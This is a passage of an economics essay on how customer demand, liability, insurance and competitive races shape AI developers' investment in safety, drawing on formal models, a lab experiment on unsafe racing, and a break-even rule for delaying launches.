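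Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that give AI agents access to their systems, and sets the total damage from a breach at (1 + e) times the firm's own expected loss. If e is 9, the firm counts a tenth of the damage when it decides how much authority to give an agent and how well to defend it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to checking AI's work. The share of harm a firm bears falls towards zero when the law is weak or the damage is spread thinly and appears late. Firms also do too little checking because the tools and knowledge it produces help everyone else.

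Insurance doesn't reliably restore the incentive to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that people who might be hurt themselves have some reason to be careful even when they are insured, because money doesn't make up for everything they would suffer. An insured company that might hurt others has less reason to be careful.

Liability is the usual remedy, but its effect depends on which losses the law covers. Tsoy shows that if a regulator shifts part of the customers' existing liability to the supplier, safety doesn't change, because the supplier passes the cost back through higher fees. Liability for losses that neither company paid before raises investment in safety, provided that training can prevent most of them. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable and leaves less money for safety.

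*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, observes that contracts between developers and business customers divide losses between the companies but give nothing to the person harmed. That person would have to sue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice when several companies contributed to the product.

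Safer models can increase the total harm to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm that companies' fines don't cover and finds that the best level of safety investment may go down. A safer model is cheaper to use, so firms use it more, which increases any harm that training can't prevent. Anthropic's monitoring system for Fable could have the same problem if it brings in many new users.

### Speed, rivals and catastrophe

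Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk, and the model doesn't include a release date. The supplier can train for as long as it likes without anyone else launching first, whereas in release-and-patch models of ordinary software, a supplier loses by waiting. Tsoy sketches a version with several suppliers and argues that rivals would lower fees without changing safety investment. But in that version suppliers and customers match before anyone invests, for example at random, so no supplier loses a customer by being late. The model therefore can't be used to test whether customers make developers hurry.

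Models of races between developers have the opposite gap, since they include speed and catastrophe but hardly any customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, but each considers only its own potential loss. The race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint gains, it would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

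These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would choose that pace. The reasoning about causes is more useful than the figures. In this scenario, impatience and shared danger explain only a small part of the hurry, so the prize for winning must explain the rest.

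Gan leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoffs, but customers could well determine the size of the prize. If businesses gave nearly all their spending to whichever developer came first, winning would be worth more and the race would be faster. If they kept dividing their work among several suppliers, as most large companies did in early 2026, a developer that came second would lose less income.

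Customers also use chips that could otherwise train new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a developer that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research, and considers whether to take more for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers allows more safety research before new capabilities arrive, without changing when they arrive. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time but also means more months of running dangerous systems.

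Customers' demand for computing probably doesn't slow research much. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing that goes to research delays the end of the race only from 18 months to about 22, because the total supply of chips keeps growing. Customers' payments also help buy more chips.

Steady income could make developers more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster whenever their technology gets too far ahead of safety. The only stable outcome is a race if the risk, the pace of safety progress and the firms' continuing income are all low, and mutual restraint if all three are high. A firm with a large, secure income has more to lose from a disaster that would end that income. Long contracts with business customers could therefore encourage restraint, while contracts that go to the winner of each launch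 would encourage a race.

Restraint also depends on what rivals know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that doubt whether their rival is rational. When trust in the rival's rationality is low enough, both firms keep going until the disaster happens. Customers might help by demanding early disclosure of what a developer's internal models can do, but few have had a reason to ask.

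### An experiment with a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

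In each round, the players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

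| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

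The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, which turns an even chance into about a 70% chance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind was associated with an increase of about a third in the odds of an Unsafe choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the association was in the opposite direction. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these analyses as exploratory and warn that they don't establish cause.

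The prize may explain much of the behaviour. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 7 each. A lead of half a step is worth 50 points, so even a cautious player has reason to take a small risk, and an opponent who sees it has reason to do the same. Dividing the prize more evenly would weaken that temptation, but the experimenters kept the prize the same in every group.

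The experiment provides limited evidence about companies. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no safety staff, regulators or reputation to consider. They had no customers, since the prize came from the experimenters. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their mistakes would harm others. The results make it more plausible that one developer's shortcut leads to another's, but they don't establish how often that happens or how much customers contribute to it.

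### When buyer pressure should raise safety

These results can be combined into a rough rule for a developer that is deciding whether to delay a launch for more safety work. Let H be the expected harm that the delay would prevent, s the share of that harm that would have fallen on customers, and v the share of the improvement that customers can recognise before they buy. The developer collects a fraction φ of what the improvement is worth to them. If S is the profit it loses to rivals by waiting, and it has no other motive, the delay pays when

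φvsH > S.

Suppose a month's delay would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, φ is 0.5 and customers can see the whole improvement. The earlier, generous estimate of the sales Anthropic would lose from a month's delay, about $0.42 billion, can stand in for S. If customers would have borne all the harm, the delay is worth $1 billion to the developer, so the developer waits. If they would have borne 10%, the delay is worth $0.1 billion and the developer launches. The developer breaks even when customers would have borne 42% of the harm, or 84% if they can see only half of the improvement.

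The delay is much better for society than the developer's calculation suggests, because most of S goes to a rival rather than being lost, though customers do go without a better model for a month. The developer's choice is therefore biased towards speed even when customers bear a good part of the harm. If they bear none of it, waiting is unprofitable for the developer however large H is.

| Condition | Buyer pressure should raise safety when | Buyer pressure should lower safety when |
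|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Customers lose money from failures | Outsiders bear the harm and safeguards cost time or sales |
| What customers can see | Failures show up in trials | Failures appear after the sale or somewhere else |
| What customers do about a late model | They wait, or have long contracts | They move to a rival and stay there |
| What rivals do | They must meet the same minimum | They can launch without one |

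Pressure from buyers lowers safety when the harm falls on outsiders and the safeguard against it delays the model, blocks buyers' legitimate requests or stores their data. Buyers then have a reason to prefer a supplier without the safeguard, and they would not suffer the harm it prevents. If a safeguard causes no delay and doesn't get in buyers' way, they will be indifferent to it and the developer can keep it, even if the harm falls on outsiders.

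Software companies reward testing for coding errors much more than testing for misuse. If a developer has four weeks to divide between the two, stronger demand from software companies could lead to a model that is more reliable but less tested for misuse, even if the launch date stayed the same.

If every developer had to complete the same month of testing, S would shrink because no rival could launch without completing it. With S at $0.1 billion, the break-even share in the example falls from 42% to 10%. Buyers could get part of this effect by requiring the same minimum testing in all their contracts, though they would have little reason to include tests for harms that fall entirely on others.
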